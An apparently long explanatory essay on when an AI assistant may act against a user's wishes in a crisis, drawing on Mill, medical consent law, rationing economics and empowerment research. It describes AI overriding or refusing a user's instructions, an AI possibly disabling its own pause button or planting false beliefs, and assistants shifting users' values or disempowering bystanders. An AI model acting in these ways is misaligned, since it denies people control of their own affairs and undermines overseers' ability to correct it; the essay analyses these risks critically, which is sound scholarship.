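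The value of deciding for herself, *k*, offsets the cost of delay, *c*, so the threshold becomes *q* + (*c* − *k*)/10. The formula also leaves out partial measures. The AI could sell a tenth of the fund now, or place an order to sell only if the price falls below a certain level. Either would lower *c* and leave most of the decision to her.

Delay can make a helpful treatment harmful. Tranexamic acid is a drug that stops blood clots from breaking down. In a large trial described in *Prehospital tranexamic acid for trauma victims*, 4.9% of injured patients who received the drug died of bleeding, compared with 5.7% of those who received a placebo. Among patients treated more than three hours after the injury, 4.4% died of bleeding with the drug and 3.1% with the placebo. If a doctor spends those three hours looking for a relative to ask for permission, the treatment may do harm by the time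 the relative agrees.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

In the standard example of soft paternalism, from the last chapter of *On Liberty*, an officer grabs a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge. We don't need to calculate *c* to see why the officer may do this. Mill argues that it does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

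This exception applies only when the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn the man. If there is just a danger that the bridge will give way, Mill says that nobody but the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the officer may warn him but not hold him back.

Suppose that, while the banks are failing, the woman tries to move her savings to an account that the AI knows belongs to a fraudster. The AI may stop the payment, since she does not want to give her money to a thief. Now suppose she wants to withdraw everything because she fears her own bank will fail, and the AI thinks it will probably survive. Withdrawing the money is then only a risk, so Mill would have the AI warn her and then pay out.

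Mill also makes an exception for children, the delirious and people in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly. This exception is much harder to limit, because nearly everyone is frightened in a crisis. An official who took any strong emotion as enough could treat a whole population like the man on the bridge. Yet some people are frightened because they have understood the situation correctly. On Mill's wording, the test is whether the person can still reflect. The AI could check this by asking the woman what she expects to happen if she is wrong about the bank, without considering whether it agrees with her.

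Persad uses Mill's bridge example to separate mistakes of fact from disagreements about value. Someone who refuses a vaccine because she thinks it contains a microchip is like the man who does not know that the bridge is broken. Someone who refuses on religious grounds may not be mistaken about any fact. Persad thinks policy might properly treat the two differently. However, a mistake of fact was not enough for Mill, who also required that there be no time to warn the person. A pandemic lasts for months, which leaves plenty of time to correct such a mistake. The example therefore supports very few pandemic restrictions, at least where their aim is to protect the person restricted.

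### Patients who cannot answer

Emergency medicine has a similar exception, with more detailed limits. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, sets out these limits in *Decision making and consent*. Even in an emergency, a doctor must presume that a conscious patient can decide, and must ask her. If she is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and the doctor cannot find out what she wants, he may give whatever treatment is immediately necessary to save her life or prevent a serious deterioration. If several treatments would do, he should pick the one that least restricts her rights and freedoms, including her future choices. Once she has recovered enough to understand, he must tell her what he did and why, and discuss any further treatment with her.

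American doctors rely on *implied consent*. According to LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception*, a guide for health professionals, they may assume that an unconscious patient would agree to emergency care because a reasonable person would. An article on MDedge, a medical news site, gives the guiding principle as whether waiting for consent could cause the patient significant harm. The treatment need not be lifesaving. This is another form of *c*, with a minimum size.

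Unlike the formula, implied consent never outweighs a refusal. According to LSU Law's *Refusal of Care*, a doctor who disagrees with a patient's refusal, waits until she is unconscious and then treats her commits battery, however badly she needed the treatment. LSU Law identifies the main abuse of the exception as using it to treat chronically ill patients who cannot consent but need only routine care. These patients should have a legal guardian, because there is time to appoint one.

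Medical researchers have some evidence on how often the presumption is right. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* describes a study in which researchers scanned critically ill patients at once and asked for consent within seven days, because even asking relatives at the bedside would have taken too long. For 252 of the 291 eligible patients, the patient or someone deciding for them agreed. Five families refused, and an ethics board waived consent for the other 34, so 98% of those who answered said yes. But relatives often answered for the patient, and they were asked after the scan, when refusing could no longer prevent it. A scan is also much less serious than an amputation or the sale of someone's savings.

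Doctors who run transfusion trials outside hospitals want to go further and enrol bleeding patients without seeking consent. *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* supports this if researchers notify patients or their families afterwards, let them withdraw and tell the public about the trial. An AI that sold the woman's fund while she was under anaesthetic could meet the same conditions. It would tell her when she woke up, explain its reasons and offer to buy the fund back.

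### Decisions made in advance

An AI can avoid most of the harm from delay by asking for instructions before a crisis. If the woman has already said what to do when markets collapse, following her instruction takes no time, and the threshold in the familiar crisis drops from 0.9 back to 0.7. So even if the AI should not wait for her opinion during the crash, it may still do best to follow the opinion she gave it last year.

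Under a rule of respect for choice, her instruction counts even if it does badly by this test. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman who carried a card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. The Ontario Court of Appeal held him liable for battery, with damages of $20,000 for mental distress. According to a summary of the case, the card was her only way of telling him she objected, and it stood unless he had a rational basis for doubting its validity. Trials that waive consent can respect such objections too. Air ambulance crews in *The SWiFT trial (Study of Whole Blood in Frontline Trauma)* enrol patients of any age without asking them, but exclude anyone known to object to transfusions.

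The weakness of an advance decision is that the person may not have had the actual emergency in mind. The Independent's *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency* reports the English case of Miss T, who heard that transfusions were not often needed after a Caesarean and then signed a form refusing blood. Her baby was stillborn, her condition worsened and she lost consciousness. The judge accepted that she had been capable of deciding about her treatment but ruled that her refusal did not cover the emergency that followed, so doctors could lawfully give her blood.

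The two cases differ in how much the refusal covered. Malette's card ruled out transfusions under any circumstances, while Miss T had signed a form on the understanding that she would probably not need one. If the woman tells her AI never to sell in a panic "because markets always recover", she may not have meant to include the collapse of the company that runs the fund. The AI can reduce this doubt by asking her about unlikely cases before a crisis. It should also be slow to conclude that she would have changed her mind, since almost any crisis differs from the one a person imagined.

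### Harm to others, and room for choice

The main reason for restricting people during the pandemic was that they could infect each other. That reason doesn't depend on how well people choose for their own welfare. A man may be right that he will enjoy a crowded party and recover easily from the virus, and still infect another guest, who gives it to her grandfather.

People's choices can also combine to produce a bad outcome even when each person is right about her own interests. If the woman hears that other customers are emptying their accounts, she is sensible to empty hers, because the last in the queue may get nothing. When everyone does this, the bank fails, although it might have survived if they had all waited. Better information about her own welfare would not prevent this, and neither would a more accurate AI, which would only help her withdraw her money sooner. She might well agree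 to a limit on withdrawals that applied to everyone, including her.

Neither problem requires an authority to dictate what each person does. Persad separates how much harm to allow overall from who decides how to stay within that limit. A government might aim to keep hospital admissions at a level hospitals can manage. It *leaves room for choice* if it lets people decide how to contribute to that target, though not whether to contribute.

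Persad thinks that people who complain about disrespect for their choices often want freedom from judgment or protection from the consequences, rather than respect for the choices themselves. He considers both unreasonable to expect of public policy. A man who refuses a vaccine and has to pay for extra tests has still made his own choice, and the charge arguably treats him as an adult who is responsible for it. But someone who cannot have the vaccine for medical reasons has had the choice forced on them by circumstance, and deserves accommodation at public expense.

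The line between a price and a ban is less clear than this suggests. Persad notes that on one view people can choose even what the law forbids if they accept a severe penalty, while on another view a tax on alcohol leaves room for choice and Prohibition did not. A charge that only the rich can afford is close to a ban for everyone else. Authorities also have to set most charges in advance, based on an estimate of the harm, and people who think vaccines don't work will dispute that estimate.

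He examines two ways of leaving room for choice. In a *trade*, people or countries exchange protection, or permission to take risks, for something they value more. During the pandemic, the Philippines offered to let thousands of its health workers, mostly nurses, take jobs in Britain and Germany if those countries donated vaccines. In an *offset*, someone helps pay for the burden her choice puts on others. A few American colleges charged unvaccinated students an extra fee, while most either required the vaccine or ignored the matter.

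Combining a target with trading would also address some coordination failures. Persad suggests that a government could cap the total amount of indoor activity and give businesses credits to open. A firm whose staff can work from home could sell its credits to a restaurant, which needs its staff on site. The cap would limit the spread of disease, and trading would let businesses work out which of them most need to be open.

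Some trades would defeat the purpose of the original protection. Persad discusses a medical student who gave up his place in the vaccine queue to somebody at greater risk. If the student had priority because hospitals would need him, the place was not simply his to give away. But if he had earned it by volunteering for a vaccine trial, he could pass it on as freely as he could spend a bonus. Persad also defends a grandmother who gives her place to her grandchild. An official would assume that she is at more risk, but she may know that she is dying of something else and that the child has a rare condition. That defence fails if she would then fall ill and fill a hospital bed that others need.

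### Objections to leaving room for choice

One objection is that people choose badly and find choosing exhausting, especially when they lack expertise in virology. Persad replies that authorities can offer a short menu of reasonable options, much as a doctor offers a patient several treatments that all meet the standard of care. A restaurant, for example, might choose between serving outdoors, vaccinating its staff and switching to takeaways. A short menu seems a good way to reduce exhaustion, but it prevents bad choices only to the extent that whoever writes it can tell which options are reasonable, and in a new kind of crisis perhaps nobody can yet.

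Another objection is that choice undermines solidarity, the sense that everyone is in the same boat. Persad thinks this confuses doing the same thing with caring about the same end. On his view, solidarity should depend on whether people take account of each other's needs, which one person can do by staying at home and another by paying for ventilation in a school. He is right about what solidarity is for, but he does not discuss a practical advantage of identical rules, which is that compliance is easier to see. People can see whether a neighbour is wearing a mask, but not whether he has bought an offset. They may be less willing to make sacrifices if they cannot tell that others are making them too.

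Critics also object that choice increases inequality. If poor countries can sell vaccines to rich ones, both may gain, but the rich countries may gain far more by reopening their economies sooner. Persad answers that governments could allow the trade and use some of the money rich countries earn from reopening to help poorer countries. This might reduce inequality more than a ban would, though only if governments actually transfer the money.

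Persad aims to identify the considerations that bear on how much choice governments should have left people in the pandemic, but he does not conclude that they should have left more or less. He treats this question as separate from how strict the overall target should be. A government could set a strict limit on deaths and let people choose how to meet it, or set a lax limit and dictate every step.

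### Scarce goods and the ability to pay

The objection about inequality is strongest when something essential is scarce. Prices let people show how much they want a good, but what they offer also depends on how much money they have. The economist Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective ...*, worked out when each effect dominates.

Weitzman's model assumes a fixed supply of a good. In the ideal distribution, each household gets what it would buy if all incomes were equal. A market gives each household what it buys at the price that uses up the supply. Rationing gives every household the same amount. To measure how far each system is from the ideal, Weitzman squares each household's shortfall or excess and averages the results.

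Suppose there are 10 litres of bottled water per household. Half the households need 4 litres more than average, perhaps because they have babies, and half need 4 litres less. In each group half are rich and half are poor. In normal times, being rich adds 2 litres to what a household buys, and being poor subtracts 2 litres. Then a flood warning makes every household want the same amount of extra water, and the price triples. The effect of income triples with it, to 6 litres.

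| Household | Ideal | Equal ration | Market, normal price | Market, tripled price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need, rich | 14 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| High need, poor | 14 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Low need, rich | 6 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Low need, poor | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 16 | 4 | 36 |

At the normal price the market does much better than rationing. At the tripled price it does much worse, and a rich household with little need for water gets more than a poor one with a baby. Weitzman's condition is that prices do better when differences in need affect what people buy more than differences in income do. In symbols, the advantage of prices is

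δ = V[need] − V[income effect],

where V is the variance, a measure of spread, and both terms are in units of the good. He notes that a higher price favours rationing, other things being equal. A crisis that drives up the price of an essential good can therefore reverse the usual case for the market. A crisis that makes people's needs more unequal, such as an illness that is dangerous only to some, pushes the other way.

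Weitzman acknowledges that his model leaves out a lot. He assumes that supply is fixed, although high prices may bring in more water from the next county. He also ignores who receives the money, which he says might be the most relevant consideration of all. He measures need by what a household buys compared with others on the same income, so a family that stockpiles bottled water out of fear counts as needing it.

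Rationing has drawbacks too. According to *Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity* (1996), an extension of Weitzman's model, a government that forbids people to resell their rations has to pay for distribution, which reduces rationing's advantage. The Econlib blog post *Who gains under non-price rationing?* claims that people died because American states spent so long arguing over how to distribute vaccines fairly. If that is true, central decisions can be too slow, just as individual choices can.

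Whether rationing is inefficient depends partly on what "inefficient" means. *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?* models India's ration shops, where households can buy limited amounts of some goods at a subsidised price. A government that cared only about efficiency would never use them, but one that cared about welfare might, because they redistribute income and insure people against sudden price rises. Similarly, letting people sell their ration tickets leaves both buyer and seller better off in their own judgement, as Weitzman points out, but the people with the greatest need may end up with less. He adds that the compensation that would in theory let everyone gain from a market is practically never paid. This is a serious problem for Persad's suggestion that rich countries' gains from reopening sooner could help poorer ones.

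### What people on the spot know

Persad gives three reasons to leave room for choice when possible. One is the inherent value of shaping one's own life, which he thinks may count for more when a choice rests on deeply held values than when it rests on a factual mistake. The others are that the people making the choices have local knowledge and that their different choices create natural experiments.

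The argument from local knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he thought much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people and often goes out of date before anyone can report it. Statistics do not capture it, because compiling them requires lumping together things that differ in place and quality.

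Hayek's argument seems to reverse the usual claim about emergencies. He thought that the faster circumstances change, the more decisions must be left to the "man on the spot", because sending all his knowledge to a central board and waiting for orders takes too long. In a flood, for instance, someone who knows that the lane behind the church is still dry should not have to wait for permission to use it.

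But Hayek also says that the man on the spot cannot decide well from local knowledge alone, because he must fit his decision to what everyone else is doing. In normal times he can learn enough from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. A driver who takes the dry lane has no such signal that 500 others are about to do the same. An infection has no price either, unless a government adds one through something like Persad's credits or taxes. Hayek's argument therefore supports individual choice in a crisis only where people can find out how their choices fit together.

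Natural experiments help when nobody knows which response is best. If neighbouring states respond differently to a new disease, researchers can compare the results, as long as they allow for other differences between the states. Persad accepts that randomising would provide the same evidence without choice, but he expects it to be hard to enforce in rich countries. An AI that made the same decision for all its customers would lose this evidence. If it sold every customer's funds on the first morning of the banking crisis, it would have no customers who kept theirs for comparison.

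### Who declares a crisis, and what ends it

If people lose some of their say in a crisis, it matters who can declare one. Persad does not address this question and discusses crises that people have already recognised. In emergency medicine, the doctor who wants to treat without consent also decides that there is an emergency, because nobody else is there in time. Courts can review that decision later. LSU Law explains that a hospital sued for treating a child without the parents' consent can defend itself by showing that it was reasonable to believe there was an emergency. American juries are unlikely to punish a hospital for helpful treatment given in good faith, and are much harsher when a child has died because the hospital withheld treatment for lack of a signature.

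An AI that could declare its own emergencies would face a weaker check, since it may act for millions of people before any court hears a case. Whether it had to ask would depend on its own estimate of *c*, so an AI that exaggerated the harm from waiting would give itself authority even without a bad motive. A trigger that the AI does not control would be safer. For example, the woman could specify a fall of 20% in a day, or a regulator could announce that the emergency rules apply. Such triggers will sometimes miss a real crisis, but that is acceptable if false alarms are more common.

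The exception can end before the crisis does. Under the GMC rules, a doctor must go back to discussing treatment with the patient once she regains the capacity to decide, even if she is still gravely ill. Likewise, the AI's reason for acting without the woman ends when she comes out of her meeting, even if banks keep failing for a month.

Restrictions that protect other people last longer, and it is harder to say when they should stop. Persad observes that no number of deaths is obviously the right one to accept, and that aiming for zero is impossible. He suggests looking at what it costs to prevent more harm. For example, a government prepared to spend up to $100,000 to save a year of life should continue a ventilation programme that saves one for $20,000 and drop a ban on concerts that costs $500,000 for each year saved. People may still be dying when the ban ends, and different measures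 will end at different times. It is difficult to put a price on what a ban takes away, since the loss from a cancelled wedding is much greater than the catering bill. Persad thinks leaving room for choice may help, because it shows which measures people find burdensome.

### Handing fast decisions to AI

Some people think speed is a reason to let AIs make the most important decisions generally. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs could eventually be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than any human decision-maker. On this view, very rapid technological progress would force people to make many grave decisions in a short time, and averting some threats might require deciding faster than any human could. Keeping a person in charge, even with excellent AI advice, would then make the response too slow.

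The essay compares a human veto over such an AI to letting a chess novice veto Magnus Carlsen's moves. But its author considers present systems too incoherent to be handed power. Before any handover, the author wants people to have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims, and to have tested them on lower stakes, such as running a company. The author also wants an early handover to be reversible by law. The argument therefore does not support an AI that takes a decision away from people during a crisis because they are too slow.

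Even for AIs that pass these tests, the need for speed is an argument only against asking people at the last moment, and people can also decide beforehand. People chose in advance when an airbag should inflate, and engineers tested it, so nobody has to consult the driver during a crash. An AI could respond to a cyberattack in milliseconds under rules that a government had debated for a year. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that the worst threats will be ones nobody foresaw, so the rules will not cover them. That is a fair point, and the case of Miss T shows how this happens. But the AI also has less reason to be confident in an unforeseen situation, so a temporary, reversible measure may be better than either a slow human decision or a fast irreversible one.

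The comparison with chess also assumes that the AI and the novice want the same thing. Carlsen's results show that he is good at winning, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. There is no such record for decisions about unprecedented threats, and running a company well is only loosely related to them. A novice's veto would spoil Carlsen's play, but it would be useful if he had started playing to lose. The essay answers that people should not hand over power until they have good evidence about the AI's aims. How well this protects them depends on how good that evidence can be, which is still unsettled.

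Hayek's point about the man on the spot supports neither side completely. A single AI directing everything from a data centre would lack the local knowledge that he thought central boards lacked. An AI assistant that talks to the woman every day might have much of that knowledge, and could pass on the wider information that people on the spot need. This supports using AIs to help many people decide quickly more than it supports letting a few AIs decide for them.

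Some of the hurry may also come from the AIs themselves. Suppose every saver's AI watches the same bank and is ready to withdraw within a second of bad news. Each AI is right to move first, since its customer would lose heavily by waiting, but together they can destroy a sound bank before anyone has checked whether the news is true. Faster AIs would only shorten the run. A rule that delayed all withdrawals by a day would reduce what everyone loses by waiting, and would give the woman time to come out of her meeting and decide.

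## Preserving people's options instead of estimating their welfare

While the woman is in her meeting, her AI may not know what she will want to do with her money afterwards, but it can try to make sure she will be able to do it. Some researchers propose this as a general aim for AI assistants. An AI that is unsure what is good for people would protect and extend their ability to pursue whatever they turn out to want. It would need a way to measure how much a person can do, but not a theory of welfare or a correct guess about anyone's goals.

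### Counting exits in bits

The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world.

Suppose someone has to leave a room by one of four exits, each leading to a different street. A friend outside who doesn't know which exit she will use needs two yes-or-no questions to find out where she will end up, so his uncertainty is 2 *bits*. Once he knows her exit, he has no uncertainty left. Her choice can therefore carry 2 bits of information. If a guard locks two of the exits, one question is enough, and her empowerment falls to 1 bit. In symbols,

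*E* = max [H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)],

where *A* is her action and *S* is the later state. H(*S*) is the uncertainty about that state before anyone knows her action, H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and the maximum is over all the ways she might mix her actions. With four exits, H(*S*) is largest when she uses each a quarter of the time, so *E* = log₂4 − 0 = 2. With two exits, *E* = log₂2 − 0 = 1.

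Empowerment measures control as well as the number of places a person might reach. If every exit led to a bus that took her to one of the four streets at random, she could still end up in any of them. But H(*S*) and H(*S* | *A*) would both be 2 bits, so her empowerment would be zero.

### Assistants that clear the way

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment. In their example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening the right two.

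In their first experiment, blocks surrounded a simulated person on a small grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. The person was trying to reach a square that the assistant did not know. Du and colleagues compared their method with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The results over 100 trials, with the person starting in the centre, were:

| The assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
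|---|---|---|
| Infers which of two goals is right, when one is | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers which of two goals is right, when neither is | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Assistants that tried to infer the person's goal failed when they moved a block onto it, because the person then waited beside the block and the assistants learned nothing new. Maximising empowerment avoided this failure but took more steps. Du and colleagues accept that inference is better when the assistant has a short, correct list of possible goals.

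They also had 20 people play a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's controls but could not see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose training also rewarded a rough stand-in for empowerment. This measure was based on how widely random moves would spread the craft's final positions. The second copilot mainly kept the craft steady. Players found that it made parts of the task easier but did not report significantly more control.

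*Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for more complicated settings. Its measure, *effective empowerment*, depends on how the person actually behaves instead of on the best possible mix of actions. If someone uses the four exits with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, her effective empowerment is 1.75 bits. If she always uses the same exit, it is zero, even when the other three are open.

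They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the human's part. The average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
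| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but the methods it was compared with were weak. A helper that moved at random did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the third. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum on how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is a strong assumption about people.

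In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. They trained it to fill in text that a language model could easily predict and to stop where the next step was hard to predict, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use it than the same model without this training and with suggestions capped at 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and people accepted a slightly higher share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). This is encouraging, but people may simply have liked being interrupted less, since its suggestions were both fewer and about half as long. The tasks were also competition puzzles, with little at stake for the participants.

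### Power over many possible goals

A more ambitious proposal covers whole populations. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want an AI to consider many goals that people might have, without forming any belief about which ones they actually have. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability *V* that the person would achieve it if she tried. Her power, in bits, is then

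*W* = log₂ (sum of *V*² over all the goals).

If she can choose any one of *k* goals and be certain of achieving it, her power is log₂*k*, so four reliable exits again give 2 bits. Squaring *V* makes reliability count. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, but someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, has none. (The exponent can be any number above 1. Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment.)

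The measure also allows for people's mistakes. Suppose each option on a menu serves a different goal, and a person chooses by the noisy-choice model with moderate care (β = 2, where a higher β means a more careful chooser).

| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

The AI would offer her six options, since twenty would leave her hardly better off than two.

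What a person can achieve also depends on what she expects other people to do. The AI assumes that these expectations are fixed and partly based on social norms. It also assumes that she plans for the worst thing the AI itself might do, unless it has publicly ruled that out. This gives the AI a reason to make binding promises that she can plan around.

Heitzig and Potham add up power across people by giving each person a penalty of 2^(−*W*), which is 1 divided by her number of certain options. The AI tries to keep the total penalty low. Reducing someone from two options to one raises her penalty from 1/2 to 1. Giving a million more options to another person who already has two cannot make up for this, because it lowers that person's penalty by less than 1/2. Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting a person's last choice.

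But the protection works only against a trade with one other person. If taking away one woman's last choice let three other people go from two options to four, their penalties would fall by 3/4 in total, and the AI would make the trade. The penalty therefore gives each option much more weight when a person has few left, but it does not forbid taking away their last choice.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective on a small grid with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Because there was only one human, they did not test the part of the objective that adds up across people. Most of their claims about the AI's likely behaviour come from analysing simple cases on paper, and some are worrying. The AI might give people false beliefs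 about one another if that helped them achieve more, and it might disable its own pause button if it thought itself very helpful. They call for independent researchers to look for further failures.

### How an obliging AI can use up options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can do what people intend and still fail to protect their options, because what happens to people partly shapes their intentions. An AI that aims for their approval can earn it by solving their problems, or by making their wants simpler and easier to satisfy. People might not notice, since research in psychology suggests that they can feel in control of events when they aren't.

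Their simulations model a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that pay equally well on average. When only random outside influences changed how much the person valued each option, all four mostly stayed in use over 10,000 choices. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever option it judged the most valuable. Its influence on the person's values was 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet one option gradually displaced the other three. An AI that knew only the person's original values also narrowed the choices, but less. A fixed limit on how far the AI could lower an option's value preserved the options better, though Mitelut and colleagues accept that this result is trivial.

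The simulations show that a tiny influence can matter if it keeps pushing in the same direction, because its effects add up while random influences tend to cancel out. They don't show how often this happens, since Mitelut and colleagues built the AI's influence on values into the model. The simulated person also earned more reward with the AI than without it. If that reward measures welfare, the change was an improvement. It was a harm only if options matter apart from the reward they bring, or if values that the AI has shifted are a poor measure of welfare.

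The measure of agency that Mitelut and colleagues propose also requires estimating welfare. It counts only goals that promote well-being, weights each by its contribution to long-term well-being, and penalises the loss of any of them. They also want AIs to take over more and more of this evaluation from people. If the AI thinks the workshop would be bad for the woman, it could leave the workshop out of the goals it counts and conclude that blocking it doesn't reduce her agency.

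### Options that nobody wants

Measures that leave welfare out have the opposite fault, because they count options that are not worth having. A free choice among 4,000 investment funds counts as about 12 bits, while a choice between keeping a job and leaving it counts as 1. If an AI ignored the woman's limited attention and could offer her only one of these choices, it would offer her the funds. Allowing for mistakes, as Heitzig and Potham do, would shorten the list of funds, but a well-organised list of eight would still count as more power than the choice about her job.

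The number of options also depends on how finely the AI describes the world. If its model records the colour of a shop door, nine shades of paint count as nine different outcomes. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, which requires some view of what people care about.

Effective empowerment reduces the problem, since options that a person almost never takes add little to the measure. But it may give too little weight to options that matter to her even though she turns them down. Suppose a woman goes to the same church every Sunday and would never worship anywhere else. Her choice of where to worship carries no information, so an AI using this measure would count no loss if a government closed every other church and temple in the city.

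### Other people's options

Increasing one person's power can also reduce other people's. If the woman's AI keeps her options open by reserving every empty shop in the street while she decides, everyone else looking for premises has fewer to choose from.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this on 400 randomly generated grids, each containing a user, an assistant and a bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left it with less empowerment than an assistant moving at random would have. Depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander was disempowered on 27% to 56% of the grids when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and on 49% to 96% when the assistant inferred the user's goal and pursued it. The highest rate, 96%, was for assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps.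 Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as interference.

The option-preserving assistant was often the less harmful of the two, but it still did harm. On one grid it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on that goal. On another it left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. That bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant, and counted as disempowered only because an assistant moving at random would sometimes have freed it.

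The natural reply is to count everybody's options, and Yang and colleagues tried this with an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. On the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less, and Yang and colleagues have no principled way to weight the two people's empowerment. Equal weights seem wrong for a personal assistant, since the woman hired it to find premises for her, not to share them out fairly. A better approach might be to let the AI help her as much as it can within limits that protect other people, such as a rule against reserving more shops than she could use.

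### Choices that close off other choices

Savings are useful for almost anything, so an AI that protects future options has a strong reason to leave them alone. Suppose the woman's savings would let her do any one of eight things this year, including opening the workshop. If she does any of the other seven, she will have the same eight options next year. If she opens the workshop, she will have only two, which are to keep running it or to close it. An AI that simply adds up her options over both years gets these results:

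| | Power this year | Power next year |
|---|---|---|
| It will carry out any instruction | 3 bits | 1 bit if she opens the workshop, otherwise 3 |
| It will refuse to fund the workshop | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |

Refusing gives a total of 5.61 bits. Complying gives 6 bits minus twice the probability that she chooses the workshop, so the AI should comply only if that probability is below about 19%. A welfare-maximiser would treat her instruction as evidence in favour of the workshop, but this AI would treat it as a reason to refuse, because it suggests she would choose the workshop. Refusing is again paternalistic, since the AI overrides her for her own sake, even though it no longer claims to know what is good for her. It is hard paternalism if she understands what she is giving up.

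Similarly, when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in their spacecraft game, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing altogether. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a couple who want a child. Having one leaves them with fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs them. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to give a person the means to harm herself only if it predicts that she will most probably not use them.

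Defenders of the proposal can reply that an AI that never releases the money has not kept the workshop open as an option. Heitzig and Potham make this argument. They expect their AI to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, because waiting lets the person keep the choice for longer and gives her a chance to correct a mistake. But they expect it to obey eventually, since otherwise she would never have had the choice. In one of their simple models, with a human error rate of 10%, the AI asks twice and then obeys.

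Two requests for confirmation are a small inconvenience if they prevent a serious mistake. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the AI will obey. In the savings example, the AI counts the workshop as a lost option when it refuses, but that loss is only 0.19 bits a year, compared with the 2 bits she would lose next year by opening it. If the AI ignored her instruction and treated all eight choices as equally likely, complying would score slightly higher over two years (5.75 bits against 5.61). If it also counted a third year, with the same choice each year unless she had already opened the workshop, refusing would again score higher.

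Another reply is that the proposal was meant for an AI that does not know what a person wants, and the woman has said what she wants. Du and colleagues hope to combine their method with goal inference, so that the assistant would pursue a person's goal when it knew it and protect her options when it did not. This would remove most of the conflict in the savings case. But an AI that decides for itself whether it knows her goal could still protect her options instead whenever it doubted her instruction. To prevent this, designers would have to make the AI treat a competent person's instruction as decisive, which the empowerment formula does not do.

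They could also turn the aim into a limit on the AI's own conduct. The AI would not close off a person's options without her consent, but she could close off as many as she liked. Unlike maximising options, this limit respects a person's choice to bind herself. Someone who marries or signs a ten-year lease wants some options to be gone, partly because other people won't rely on her while she still has them.

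Under such a limit, the AI could tell the woman that the workshop would be hard to reverse, ask whether she wants to keep a few months' rent in reserve, and then send whatever she asked for. The limit would matter more when she has given no instruction. During her meeting, for example, it would stop the AI from locking her savings into a five-year bond without asking her, even at a very good interest rate.

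## How AI assistants handle choices that look bad for the user

An AI that expects the workshop to fail can respond without keeping the woman from her money. It can *advise* her by telling her what it expects and why. It can *add friction*, for instance by asking her to confirm the sale or making her wait a day for it. It can also *decline to help*, which leaves her free to make the sale herself or ask somebody else. It could instead *override* her, which takes the decision away from her.

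When the AI holds her money, however, it overrides her by declining to sell. Repeated requests for confirmation can also override her if they delay her so long that someone else gets the lease.

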